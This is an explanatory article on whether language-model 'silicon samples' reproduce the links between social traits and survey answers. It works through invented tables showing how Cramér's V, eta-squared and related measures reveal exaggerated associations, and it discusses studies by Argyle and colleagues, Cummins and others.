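# Do simulated surveys keep the links between social position and attitudes? Cramér's V and exaggerated association in language-model respondents

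## Simulated surveys and the measurement of association

In a simulated survey, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers the questions in place of people. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it to reply as that person would, and records the reply as if it came from an interview. Social scientists have tried the method for piloting questionnaires and estimating public opinion, and market researchers have tried it for testing products and messages. It is fast and cheap, and survey companies have begun to offer it.

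Whether such data can replace human answers depends on what the researcher wants from them. Sometimes an overall percentage is enough, such as the share of Americans who worry about climate change. But most research questions are about links, such as whether Democrats worry more than Republicans, and by how much. Statisticians call such a link an association, meaning that knowing one variable helps to predict the other. A simulation can get every overall percentage right and still get the associations badly wrong. Measuring that error requires a number for the strength of an association. For answers that fall into categories, a standard choice is Cramér's V, which the statistician Harald Cramér published in 1946.

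### Making a simulated survey

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the usual method, which they called "silicon sampling", in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They took thousands of participants in real American surveys and wrote a short first-person backstory for each from that person's recorded traits. They then had GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, continue each backstory, which gave every participant one artificial counterpart. Later papers use the terms silicon samples, synthetic respondents or synthetic users. All of these are simulated respondents, meaning sets of survey answers that a language model produces in the role of a described person.

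This description is called the persona. The survey company Verasight gives the example of a 61-year-old white woman with a bachelor's degree and an income of $50,000 to $75,000, who lives in Florida and is a moderate and a political independent. The question follows the persona. In this case, it is whether she approves of the way Donald Trump is handling his job as president, with the same five answer options as in the company's survey of real people. Verasight randomises whether the list starts or ends with "strongly approve", as it would for human respondents. The model's choice goes into the data file, and the procedure starts again with the next persona.

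Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same persona can produce different answers on different runs, and many researchers run each one repeatedly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, wrote personas for 9,249 respondents to an American survey about the arts, using seven recorded traits such as age, race, education and income. They ran each persona 60 times in total across three models, producing 554,940 simulated respondents.

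Researchers base simulated respondents on real people for two reasons. First, the text on which a model was trained does not represent the population. Argyle and colleagues dealt with this by taking their backstories from nationally representative samples, so the researcher supplies the right mix of people and the model only has to supply how people of each kind answer. Second, the simulated answers can be compared with real ones. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one participant in the European Social Survey, and used that participant's own answers as the benchmark. Since the two sets of respondents have identical traits, a difference in how well the traits predict the answers must come from how the answers were produced. The real answers in such a comparison form the human reference sample.

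When a questionnaire has many questions, researchers must also choose whether to show the model its earlier answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, included a few of each simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt for the next question. They note that most earlier studies put each question to the model separately. The model then has no record of what "the same person" already answered, and two answers can be associated only because both depend on the persona. It therefore helps to distinguish persona-to-answer associations, which connect a trait in the persona, such as party, with an answer, from answer-to-answer associations, which connect two answers the model produced, such as worry about climate change and support for a fuel tax.

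### Three things a simulation may get right

In a hypothetical survey, a pollster asks 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans whether they worry about climate change, and then has a language model answer for 1,000 personas with the same party affiliations.

| Invented numbers | People: worried | People: not worried | Simulation: worried | Simulation: not worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 350 | 150 | 475 | 25 |
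| Republicans | 150 | 350 | 25 | 475 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The bottom row shows the marginal distribution, the share of the whole sample giving each answer. The simulation matches the human sample exactly in this row, with half of the respondents worried in both. Each overall share is an average across the two parties, of 70% and 30% among people and of 95% and 5% in the simulation. The errors among Democrats and Republicans cancel out, so a test that uses only the bottom row cannot detect them.

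A simulation might also reproduce each individual's answer. Argyle and colleagues did not expect theirs to do this, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A simulation can also score higher on individual accuracy while reproducing the population less well. Suppose a simulated respondent's answer is related to the real person's only through party. The simulation in the table would then agree with the real answer 68% of the time, while a simulation with exactly the human shares, 70% and 30%, would agree only 58% of the time. The best score, 70%, goes to a simulation in which every Democrat worries and no Republican does.

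The simulation exaggerates the association between party and worry. The parties differ by 40 percentage points among people but by 90 in the simulation.

Social scientists tend to care most about associations between variables because their theories are about them. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, notes that matching the distributions of income and trust does not establish whether income predicts trust within a country. Psychologists also rely on associations for measurement, since they usually add the answers to several questions into one score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, point out that simulated answers can have the correct average on every question but the wrong links between questions, and that any analysis using the combined score will then produce too many false positives. If the links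 are too strong, the questionnaire will also look more reliable than it is.

Commercial uses have the same problem. A marketing team often wants to know which group of customers holds an attitude most strongly and how much that group differs from the others, a task that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, call segment targeting. A team that relied on the invented simulation would pick the right group but think the gap was more than twice its actual size.

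Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė observe that a pilot study may need only the direction of an effect, and the invented simulation correctly shows that Democrats worry more. But it would be a poor guide to how many people to interview in the real study, because that calculation also depends on the strength of the effect.

### Contingency tables, chi-square and V

A contingency table shows how many respondents fall into each combination of two variables. The table above contains two of them, one for people and one for the simulation. To measure the association in either, a statistician first calculates the counts expected if party and worry were unrelated. The expected count for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of respondents. Here, that is 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 250 for every cell.

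Chi-square (χ²) measures how far the actual counts lie from the expected ones. To calculate it, we square the difference in each cell, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. Among people, every cell differs from its expected count by 100, which gives 100² / 250 = 40 per cell and χ² = 160 for the four cells. In the simulation, every cell differs by 225, which gives 225² / 250 = 202.5 per cell and χ² = 810.

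On its own, χ² is a bad measure of strength because it grows with the sample. If the pollster interviewed 2,000 people and found the same percentages, χ² would double to 320 although the link between party and worry had not changed. It can also reach higher values in tables with more categories. Cramér's V removes both effects:

V = √( χ² / (n × (min(r, c) − 1)) )

Here n is the number of respondents, r the number of rows, c the number of columns, and min(r, c) the smaller of the two. The totals do not count as rows or columns. The expression under the main division line is the largest value that χ² could take in a table of that size, so V runs from 0, for no association, to 1, where one variable completely determines the other. With two parties and two answers, min(r, c) − 1 is 1, and the calculation is short:

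- people: V = √(160 / 1,000) = 0.40
- simulation: V = √(810 / 1,000) = 0.90

These values equal the gaps of 40 and 90 percentage points because both variables in the example split half and half. The two measures are not equal in general.

V does not depend on the order of the answers or on any numbers assigned to them. It works equally well for religion, region or a choice among five candidates, which is one reason it suits survey data. Argyle and colleagues used it in 2022 to compare GPT-3's answers with those of real Americans. The sample size needed to detect an association with a chi-square test is roughly proportional to 1 / V². A researcher who planned a survey around the simulated V of 0.90 would therefore interview about a fifth of the people needed to detect the real association of 0.40.

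### Eta-squared

Many of the same studies report eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. The rest is within-group variation, the disagreement among people in the same social position. Calculating η² requires numerical answers. If "worried" is coded as 1 and "not worried" as 0, a group's average is the share of its members who are worried.

Among human respondents, the party averages are 0.70 and 0.30, each 0.20 away from the overall average of 0.50. The variance between groups is therefore 0.20² = 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly is 0.25, so η² = 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. In the simulation, each party average is 0.45 away from 0.50, so the variance between groups is 0.45² = 0.2025 and η² = 0.2025 / 0.25 = 0.81.

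So η² equals V² in this example (0.40² = 0.16 and 0.90² = 0.81), and this holds whenever the answer has just two options, however many groups there are. With three or more options the two can differ, because only η² depends on the numbers assigned to the answers. Chen and colleagues' "stereotyping index" is the model's η² minus the human η². They also subtracted the human V from the model's V to check that their result did not depend on how the answers were numbered. The invented simulation would score 0.65 on the index and 0.50 on the difference in V.

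The calculation also shows that the exaggeration comes from a loss of variation within the parties. Total variance is 0.25 in both samples, since half of each worries. In the simulated sample, however, most of the unworried Democrats and worried Republicans are missing, so variance within the parties falls by more than three quarters, from 0.21 to 0.0475. Variance between the parties rises by the same amount.

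Multiples taken from different measures are hard to compare. For the same counts, the simulated association is 2.25 times the human one by V and about five times by η². The same problem arises with the correlation coefficient r and with R². The coefficient r is common for answers on numeric scales, and in a two-by-two table it has the same size as V. R² extends η² to several traits at once, giving the share of variation that age, party, education and other traits explain together.

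### Exaggerated, attenuated and spurious associations

An association is exaggerated when it is stronger in the simulated data than in the human reference sample, as with a V of 0.90 compared with 0.40, and attenuated when it is weaker. If party had affected the model's answers only slightly, producing 300 worried Democrats and 200 worried Republicans, half of the sample would still be worried, but V would be 0.20.

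A spurious association is present in the simulated data but absent or negligible among people. Suppose that 255 of 500 home owners and 245 of 500 renters worry, which gives a V of 0.02, while in the simulation 325 owners and 175 renters worry, which gives a V of 0.30. Anyone who saw only the simulated data would report a divide between owners and renters that does not exist. The cutoff for "negligible" is a matter of convention. Chen and colleagues call a split spurious when the human groups differ by at most 10 percentage points and the simulated groups by at least 25.

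Small differences in V mean little in any of these cases, because human samples also differ from one another. A second poll of 1,000 people from the same invented population would usually give a V between 0.34 and 0.46. Good comparisons allow for this variation. Ma and colleagues resampled their human survey 30 times to see how much agreement was possible. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) split each human sample in two and measured how far the halves differed.

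Over-regularisation means that simulated answers follow a social regularity more strictly than people's answers do. (The term is unrelated to regularisation in machine learning, a penalty that keeps models simple.) In the example, Democrats tend to worry about the climate and Republicans tend not to, but 300 of the 1,000 people are exceptions, compared with only 50 in the simulation.

The literature has no settled name for this. Suchecki and Florès call it over-determination, because the persona determines the simulated answer more than the same traits determine a real person's. Chen and colleagues use both that word and "stereotyping", and Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, write about partisan stereotypes. These terms all describe links between persona and answer, while others focus more on links among answers. Bang and colleagues describe "over-constrained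 publics", borrowing "constraint" from political science, where it means how closely a person's opinions on different issues are related. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call such respondents over-coherent, and Robinson refers to exaggerated relationship strength.

*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides the simulated divergence between countries by the human divergence. It calls a result above 100% "caricature" and one below 100% "flattening".

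## How simulated associations go wrong, and when Cramér's V misleads

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Suppose a model's probabilities exactly match the human shares in the invented survey, with 70% on "worried" for a Democrat and 30% for a Republican. The simulated association can still be much too strong or too weak, because it also depends on how the program turns those probabilities into one answer per persona.

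### Always giving the most likely answer

If the program draws each answer at random according to the probabilities, V is 0.40, the same as among real people. If it always takes the most likely answer, every simulated Democrat worries, no simulated Republican does, and V is 1.

Now suppose that 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans answer "worried" to a question. Among people, V is about 0.35. But "worried" is the most likely answer for both parties, so all 1,000 simulated respondents choose it and the association disappears. Taking the most likely answer therefore exaggerates an association when the groups have different majority answers and erases it when they have the same one.

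Most simulations fall between random drawing and this extreme. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answers.

| Temperature | V if 70% and 30% worry | V if 90% and 60% worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
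| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1.00 | no association left |

In the right-hand column, V rises slightly before it collapses, so the association for the same question can look exaggerated at one temperature and flattened at another. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) reports the extreme case, in which some simulations gave the same numerical answer for the entire sample, mostly at temperature zero when the persona contained no demographic information.

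Favouring the likelier answers can't be the whole explanation for exaggerated associations, though. Bang and colleagues read the answer probabilities of two open models, Qwen and Gemma, and drew one answer at random from them without lowering the temperature. Party still explained 2.5 to 4.3 times as much of the variation as it does among people, so the exaggeration was already present in the probabilities. On Qwen, after the answer shares in each party had been adjusted to match the human ones, favouring the likelier answers raised the error in the correlations between answers from 1.65 to 2.54. Two human samples differ by 1.10 on the same measure.

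Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to ask models for a probability for each option instead of a single answer. On the American questions, this brought the overall answer shares much closer to the human ones, but the team's stereotyping index stayed positive.

### Lost disagreement within groups

An association can be exaggerated even when every group average is right. Suppose answers on a seven-point scale have a variance of 0.10 between Democrats and Republicans and 0.90 within the parties, which gives an η² of 0.10. A simulation might keep both party averages but give nearly all members of each party the same answer, so that the variance within parties falls to 0.05. Then η² rises to 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67, but a comparison of the party averages alone would not reveal the error.

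That researcher would also be far too confident in the result. The standard error of the gap between the parties depends on the variance within each party, and here the standard error would be about a quarter of its proper size.

On a yes-or-no question, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that says yes, so the variance can't change unless p does. A loss of within-group variation therefore always changes the group shares, as it did in the invented survey. Questions with more options need a separate check of the spread.

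*AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) describes a model with roughly this problem. The model's predictions captured the differences between groups in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, particularly for political stance and education, but understated the variation within most demographic groups.

The gaps between parties also widen in Bang and colleagues' data. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times the human one in one survey, while the standard deviation within parties was only 0.41 of the human value. If party explained 10% of the variation in an attitude among human respondents, the wider gap alone would raise this to 36%, and the narrower spread alone to 40%. Together they would raise it to 77%, a 7.7-fold increase, close to the 7.6-fold increase that Bang and colleagues measured.

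### One party line for every question

Links between answers can be off by even more than links between persona and answer. Suppose the invented survey also asks about a fuel tax, and support for the tax splits by party exactly as worry does. If party is the only thing that connects the two answers, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with party, which is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 with the human shares and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 with the simulated ones. An association with party that is 2.25 times too strong therefore produces an association between answers that is about five times too strong.

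People's opinions on different issues are also linked for reasons other than party, such as values that cut across party lines. Bang and colleagues show how much this matters with a simulation that uses no language model. For each respondent and question, it draws an answer at random from the human shares in that person's party. The resulting correlations between issues are only about half as strong as among people. A simulation that reproduced only the party splits, even perfectly, would therefore understate these links.

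Language models instead exaggerate associations. In Bang and colleagues' three surveys, simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers. For answers on the same issue, the ratio was lower, at 1.2 to 2.4 in the two surveys that allowed the comparison. A model that applied a single ideological rule to every question would produce this pattern. People's answers to closely related questions are already correlated, so the rule would inflate correlations most between questions that people see as largely unconnected.

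Bang and colleagues relate this to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected. Converse found consistent ideology mainly among the politically engaged minority, whereas nearly all simulated respondents answer with that kind of consistency.

Correcting the party splits doesn't fully solve the problem. After Bang and colleagues matched the answer shares within each party to the human ones, correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.2 times the human level on Qwen and 2.0 times on Gemma. This is probably because the personas also stated each person's ideology, which can put the same people on the liberal or conservative side of their party on every issue.

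### Random error in human answers

Part of the gap may come from the human data. People misread questions, guess, or answer differently depending on the day. Psychologists measure this with reliability, which they often estimate as the correlation between two answers from the same people to the same question. Random error weakens every correlation according to a simple formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

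Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans in the invented survey are worried about the climate in their settled view, but one answer in six is the opposite of the person's settled view. The pollster then records 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans as worried. V is 0.60 for the settled views but 0.40 for the recorded answers. With an answer reliability of 0.44 and party recorded without error, the formula also gives 0.60 × √0.44 = 0.40.

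A simulation with a V of 0.60 would look 50% too high in this case, even though it matched people's settled views. The simulated answers lack noise, and stereotyping need not be involved. This is an error if the simulated data are supposed to stand in for survey data, for example to plan a sample size, but arguably not if the researcher wants to know what people really think.

Missing noise can explain only a limited increase in association. When party is recorded without error, removing all the noise from an answer multiplies η² by at most 1 divided by the answer's reliability. Missing noise could therefore account for a 7.6-fold increase only if the human answers had a reliability of about 0.13, which is close to random answering.

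Bang and colleagues' measurements of the simulated respondents' reliability allow a more direct test. Qwen's simulated respondents were only 0.62 times as reliable as people after the researchers adjusted the overall answer shares, yet their answers on unrelated issues were 1.54 times as correlated as people's. Correcting both samples for noise with the formula above would raise that ratio to about 2.5. Gemma's simulated respondents were 1.09 times as reliable as people, which explains only a small part of why their answers were 2.43 times as correlated. The human figures are lower bounds on reliability, since some people change their minds between interviews.

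Noise can also hide an exaggerated association. Raising the temperature makes simulated answers more random and pulls all correlations towards zero, so a simulation may match the human correlation because the noise offsets the exaggeration.

### What V cannot detect

V measures only strength. For a table with counts a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) gives a short version of the formula:

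V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The vertical bars remove the sign. If a model reversed the parties, with 30% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans worried, V would still be 0.40 and the difference from the human V would be zero. V also ignores direction in larger tables. *Generalized Cramér's coefficient via f-divergence for contingency tables* (2022) used tables with known correlations to test a family of measures that generalises V. Positive and negative correlations of equal size gave equal values, because these measures ignore the order of the categories.

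V also ignores how far apart two answers are. If every Democrat is "very worried" and every Republican is "somewhat worried", V is 1. It is also 1 if every Republican is "not at all worried" instead. Telling these cases apart requires the group averages or a measure that uses the order of the answers.

V is undefined when all respondents give the same answer, because the formula divides zero by zero. Cummins used correlations, which have the same limitation, and had to exclude these cases, but warned readers to count them as failures of the simulation. Otherwise, the average over the remaining cases will look too good, because it leaves out the simulated answers with no variation at all.

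An answer option that the model never uses can inflate V. Suppose that seven political groups can choose among three answers, no simulated respondent chooses the third, and χ² / n is 0.16. With the empty column kept in the table, V is √(0.16 / 2) = 0.28. If the software drops that column, the divisor falls from 2 to 1 and V rises to 0.40, even though the answers are the same. The analyst should use the same divisor for both samples.

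Finally, V often cannot reach 1. Wermuth (2025) explains in *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* that V equals 1 only if each category of the variable with more categories (or of either variable, if they have the same number) occurs with just one category of the other. The marginal distributions may make that impossible. If a sample is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 90% of the whole sample is worried, V cannot exceed 0.33, even if all the unworried are Republicans.

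Wermuth's example is a table of about 102 million Christians, Jews and Muslims in Germany, Poland and Czechia. Nearly all the Muslims and Jews live in Germany, but V is only 0.13. Wermuth considers this a defect, argues that the strength of a link should not depend on how common the categories are, and proposes measures that can reach 1 whatever the marginal distributions. The low value can also be defended, because about 95% of the people in the table are Christians, so knowing someone's country hardly improves a guess about their religion.

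Wermuth's objection matters in practice for simulated surveys, because models often get the overall shares wrong. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans are worried in the human survey, but 100% and 80% are worried in the simulation. V is 0.40 in the human survey and 0.33 in the simulation, so the association looks weaker. Yet all the unworried respondents in the simulation are Republicans, and V is as high as it can be with 90% of the sample worried. It therefore makes sense to check the marginal distributions before interpreting a difference in V, or to adjust the simulated shares to the human ones first.

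### Small samples push V upward

Chance produces some association in any sample, even between unrelated variables. Since χ² is never negative, these chance associations don't average out to zero. For two unrelated variables, the average value of V² is approximately

(r − 1)(c − 1) / ((n − 1)(min(r, c) − 1))

With seven political groups, three answers and 100 respondents, this is 12 / (99 × 2) = 0.06, so a typical V is around 0.25, compared with around 0.02 for 10,000 respondents. A researcher who compared 100 simulated respondents with 10,000 real people could therefore find a difference in V of more than 0.2 even if there were no real association in either group.

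Eta-squared has the same bias. When membership in k groups is unrelated to the attitude, it averages (k − 1) / (n − 1), which is again 0.06 for seven groups and 100 respondents.

This matters for Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which compares about 100 simulated respondents per question with the full human surveys. They calculated both measures the same way for simulated and human respondents, but this does not remove a bias that depends on sample size. Their bootstrap intervals do not remove it either, because they show only how much the result varies from sample to sample. Some of the smaller differences could therefore be partly an artefact, but not the largest ones, such as the difference for confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% among simulated respondents.

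Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, offers a remedy. It subtracts the association expected by chance and slightly reduces the numbers of rows and columns:

- corrected φ² = χ² / n − (r − 1)(c − 1) / (n − 1), or 0 if this is negative
- corrected r = r − (r − 1)² / (n − 1), and likewise for c
- corrected V = √( corrected φ² / (min(corrected r, corrected c) − 1) )

In the seven-by-three table with 100 respondents, the correction lowers a V of 0.25 to 0.04 and a V of 0.35 to 0.25. In Bergsma's simulations, the correction helped most with large tables and small samples, and made little difference in two-by-two tables. A simpler precaution is to compare samples of equal size, as Bang and colleagues did, so that the bias is similar in both.

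### Other measures of the same association

Some of V's limits disappear with a different measure, though each alternative has its own. The table below applies several to the invented survey.

| Measure | People | Simulation | Simulation ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Eta-squared | 0.16 | 0.81 | 5.1 |
| Polychoric correlation | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.12 | 0.71 | 6.0 |
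| Logistic regression coefficient | 1.69 | 5.89 | 3.5 |

Polychoric correlation is meant for ordered answers. It assumes that each answer reflects an underlying continuous opinion, and that people choose an option according to which thresholds their opinion falls between. It estimates the correlation between these underlying opinions. It has a sign, it uses the order of the options, and its maximum doesn't fall when some answers are much more common than others. But it relies on the underlying opinions being normally distributed, and it becomes unstable when cells of the table are empty. Simulated data often have empty cells because they lack exceptions to the overall pattern.

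Entropy measures how varied a set of answers is. Conditional entropy is the variety that remains once we know a person's group, and information gain is the difference between the two. In the invented survey, the answers have an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing a respondent's party reduces this to 0.88 bits for human respondents and 0.29 bits for simulated ones. Like V, information gain has no sign, works for unordered categories and is too high in small samples.

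*Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues, 2024) used both Cramér's V and entropy to analyze answers, sorted into 16 categories, to an open question about the most important problem facing Germany. V gave one number for each trait in the persona, while entropy could also be calculated separately for each party's supporters, showing whose answers had lost variety. With Mixtral, entropy was especially low for supporters of the Greens and the right-wing AfD.

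A regression coefficient gives the direction of a link and its size in the units of the answer. V between education and an attitude may partly reflect differences in age or party between graduates and other people. A regression can separate these influences by holding other traits constant, if the researcher includes the right variables.

Coefficients also respond differently to the errors described earlier. When within-group variation disappears but the group averages stay the same, an ordinary linear regression still gives the correct coefficient, while η² rises from 0.10 to 0.67. Random error in numerical answers weakens a correlation but does not bias the coefficient when the answer is the outcome. A simulation can therefore pass a test based on coefficients and fail one based on η², so both are worth reporting.

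### Comparing whole sets of associations

Argyle and colleagues took eleven variables from an American election survey and calculated V for each of the 55 pairs, using both the human answers and GPT-3's. They chose V partly because it takes account of how common each answer is. Researchers usually arrange such values in a square table, or matrix, and then need a way to summarise how much the simulated matrix differs from the human one.

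Suppose four pairs of variables have V values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in the human data. One simulation doubles each value, another reverses their order, and a third has 0.25 for all four pairs.

| Invented simulation | Mean V (human: 0.25) | Mean signed difference | Mean absolute difference | Correlation across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
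| All equal | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 | undefined |

The mean and the signed difference show whether associations are too strong or too weak overall, but positive and negative errors cancel out. The absolute difference avoids this, though it favours the simulation with no pattern. The correlation across pairs measures the pattern but not the strength, so it is perfect for a simulation that doubles every association. A few strong pairs, such as party and vote choice, can also produce much of that correlation. V has no sign, so none of the four summaries would reveal a simulation in which every link ran in the wrong direction.

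Cummins found a real case of this conflict when repeating Argyle and colleagues' comparison with newer models and 500 of the survey's respondents. The best new simulation ranked the associations better than the original GPT-3 data did, with a correlation with the human matrix of 0.84 compared with 0.72. But it was less accurate about their strength, with a mean absolute difference of 0.09 compared with 0.05.

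Averaging over several simulations can mislead in the same way. In another test, Cummins had models fill in two psychological scales, one on the belief that the world is just and one on racial preference. The scales correlate at 0.26 among people. The average correlation over more than 200 simulations was close, at 0.21, but individual simulations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

Like a single V, these summaries need a human benchmark that allows for sampling variation. To get one by bootstrapping, the researcher draws respondents at random from the human data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the simulated one, then recalculates the matrix and compares it with the original matrix. Repeating this many times shows how large an error to expect from sampling alone. Splitting the human sample in half and comparing the halves serves the same purpose.

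The benchmark is only useful if the human sample is big enough. Cummins's test of the two scales had 85 participants. When Cummins split them in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically missed the human value by 0.26. By this measure, an average simulation was about as good as a second group of people, but mainly because correlations vary so much between groups of around 40 people.

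Pairwise measures can also miss patterns across many answers. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, therefore compared whole maps of opinion, which they made with multiple correspondence analysis. This method places answer options close together when the same people tend to choose them. They then used Procrustes analysis to fit the simulated map to the human one as closely as possible and measure the remaining distance. They applied this to 27 questions about immigration and ethics from the World Values Survey in Singapore, with GPT-5.4 simulating 2,012 respondents. The model estimated the average answers moderately well, but its map bore little resemblance to the human one.

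## The first comparisons: GPT-3, American voters and German opinion

Argyle and colleagues made the first well-known comparison of simulated and human associations in 2022, using GPT-3 and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. Their paper had more than 1,300 citations by the time Cummins re-examined it, and it is still usually cited as evidence that a language model can stand in for survey respondents. But most of the links in GPT-3's answers were weaker than those in people's answers, whereas later studies mostly report links that are too strong.

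Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had learned many biases, each tied to a particular social group, whereas researchers at the time tended to treat bias as a single property of a whole model. They argued that a suitable persona could therefore prompt the model to express a given group's views. They looked for a property they called algorithmic fidelity, which a model has if the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in its output mirror those in human groups.

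They proposed four criteria for it:

- Readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test").
- Readers can work out the persona's main traits from the answers (backward continuity).
- The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data (pattern correspondence).

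Only pattern correspondence is directly about associations. In the first two studies, the team had GPT-3 describe Democrats and Republicans in its own words and predict how people voted. The third study, which used Cramér's V, tested pattern correspondence most strictly.

### Eleven answers to predict a twelfth

The study used twelve questions from the 2016 survey, covering gender, race, age, education, church attendance, interest in politics, talking about politics with family or friends, patriotic feelings on seeing the American flag, ideology, party, turnout and presidential vote. Each prompt looked like an interview transcript, with a real respondent's answers to eleven of the questions. It ended with the twelfth question, which GPT-3 answered by choosing from a list. The team then repeated this with a different question left out. They merged turnout and vote choice, so the analysis has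 eleven items.

V for party and 2016 vote was 0.48 among people and 0.37 in GPT-3's data, about a quarter lower. For party and race it was 0.18 among people and 0.07 in GPT-3's data, more than half lower. Across all 110 comparisons, V was on average 0.026 lower for GPT-3. It was lower in 76, higher in 27 and equal in 7.

In the journal version, Argyle (2023), the team called this "a stunning correspondence between GPT-3 and the ANES". The description was defensible, since pairs with strong links among people generally had strong links in the simulation too. But the average of −0.026 and Cummins's mean absolute difference of 0.05 imply that about three quarters of the total error came from links that were too weak in the simulation.

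However, some of the agreement is probably not evidence of GPT-3's accuracy. The 20 comparisons that include age, out of 110, have a V of about 0.2 in both samples. If the team entered age in single years, chance alone would produce roughly that value with the 1,782 respondents who had complete data, whatever GPT-3 answered.

### Real traits on one side

Eleven items form 55 pairs, and the study made 110 comparisons because the team calculated V in two ways for each pair. For party and vote, they calculated one V between people's real party and GPT-3's answer about their vote, and another between people's real vote and GPT-3's answer about their party. Each V therefore links a human answer to a GPT-3 answer. These are persona-to-answer associations, in the terms used earlier, and the study's main analysis contains no association between two GPT-3 answers.

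This makes the task closer to filling a gap in a real questionnaire than to simulating a survey. When GPT-3 was asked to name a person's party, the prompt already contained that person's real vote and ideology. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore describes the result narrowly, saying that GPT-3 can predict one of a person's answers fairly well when given their answers to all the other questions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) adds that even this test was evaluated only at the level of the whole sample, although the prompt held enough information about each person to check individual predictions.

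In an appendix, Argyle and colleagues also calculated V with simulated answers on both sides. This is closer to what a researcher without human data would have, but it is a harder test. In the invented survey, party and worry about the climate have a V of 0.40. Suppose a model answers the worry question knowing only the person's real party, answers the party question knowing only the person's real worry, and matches the human shares exactly both times. Each simulated answer then has the correct V of 0.40 with the real answer to the other question. But the two simulated answers are linked only through the two real ones, so the V between them is 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40, or about 0.06.

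The loss would be smaller with eleven real answers in the prompt, because something like ideology would influence both simulated answers. But a model can get every question right and still produce links between its own answers that are much too weak.

In the main analysis, which used a temperature of 0.7, GPT-3 understated the associations. In the appendix, with the same questions but a temperature close to zero, it exaggerated them, by 0.059 on average and by as much as 0.70 for one pair. Since a temperature of 0.7 already favours the likelier answers a little, the associations in GPT-3's underlying probabilities were probably even weaker than those in its answers.

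### Sixty-six versions of the same test

Argyle and colleagues hoped that once researchers had established a model's fidelity on a topic, they could use simulated samples before collecting human data, or instead of collecting it. That only works if the result holds under reasonable changes to the simulation's setup. Cummins checked this by rerunning the third study in 66 configurations.

Each configuration combined four choices, any of which a researcher could defend. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 or GPT-5 mini. The temperature was 0, 0.7 or 1.5, except for GPT-5 mini, where Cummins varied the reasoning effort instead. The prompt was the original interview, a short narrative profile or a list of bullet points. It contained either all the remaining answers or a reduced set that kept demographics, church attendance and political engagement but left out party, ideology,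 vote and similar answers.

| | Correlation with the human V values | Mean absolute difference in V |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 data | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| New configurations, lowest | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| New configurations, median | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| New configurations, highest | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The new figures cover only 53 configurations. In the other 13, the model refused to guess people's gender, age or race, so the set of associations was incomplete. When Cummins dropped those three questions, all 66 configurations became usable and the correlations ranged even more widely, from 0.01 to 0.86.

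The lowest correlation in the table came from Llama 3.3 at temperature 0 with the interview prompt and the reduced profile. The highest, 0.84, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5 with the narrative prompt and the full profile. That configuration must have had fewer than 100 complete simulated respondents, because the highest correlation among those with at least 100 was 0.78. Chance inflates V in a sample that small, which may have raised this correlation. Small samples don't fully explain the wide range, because correlations in the larger samples also went down to 0.23.

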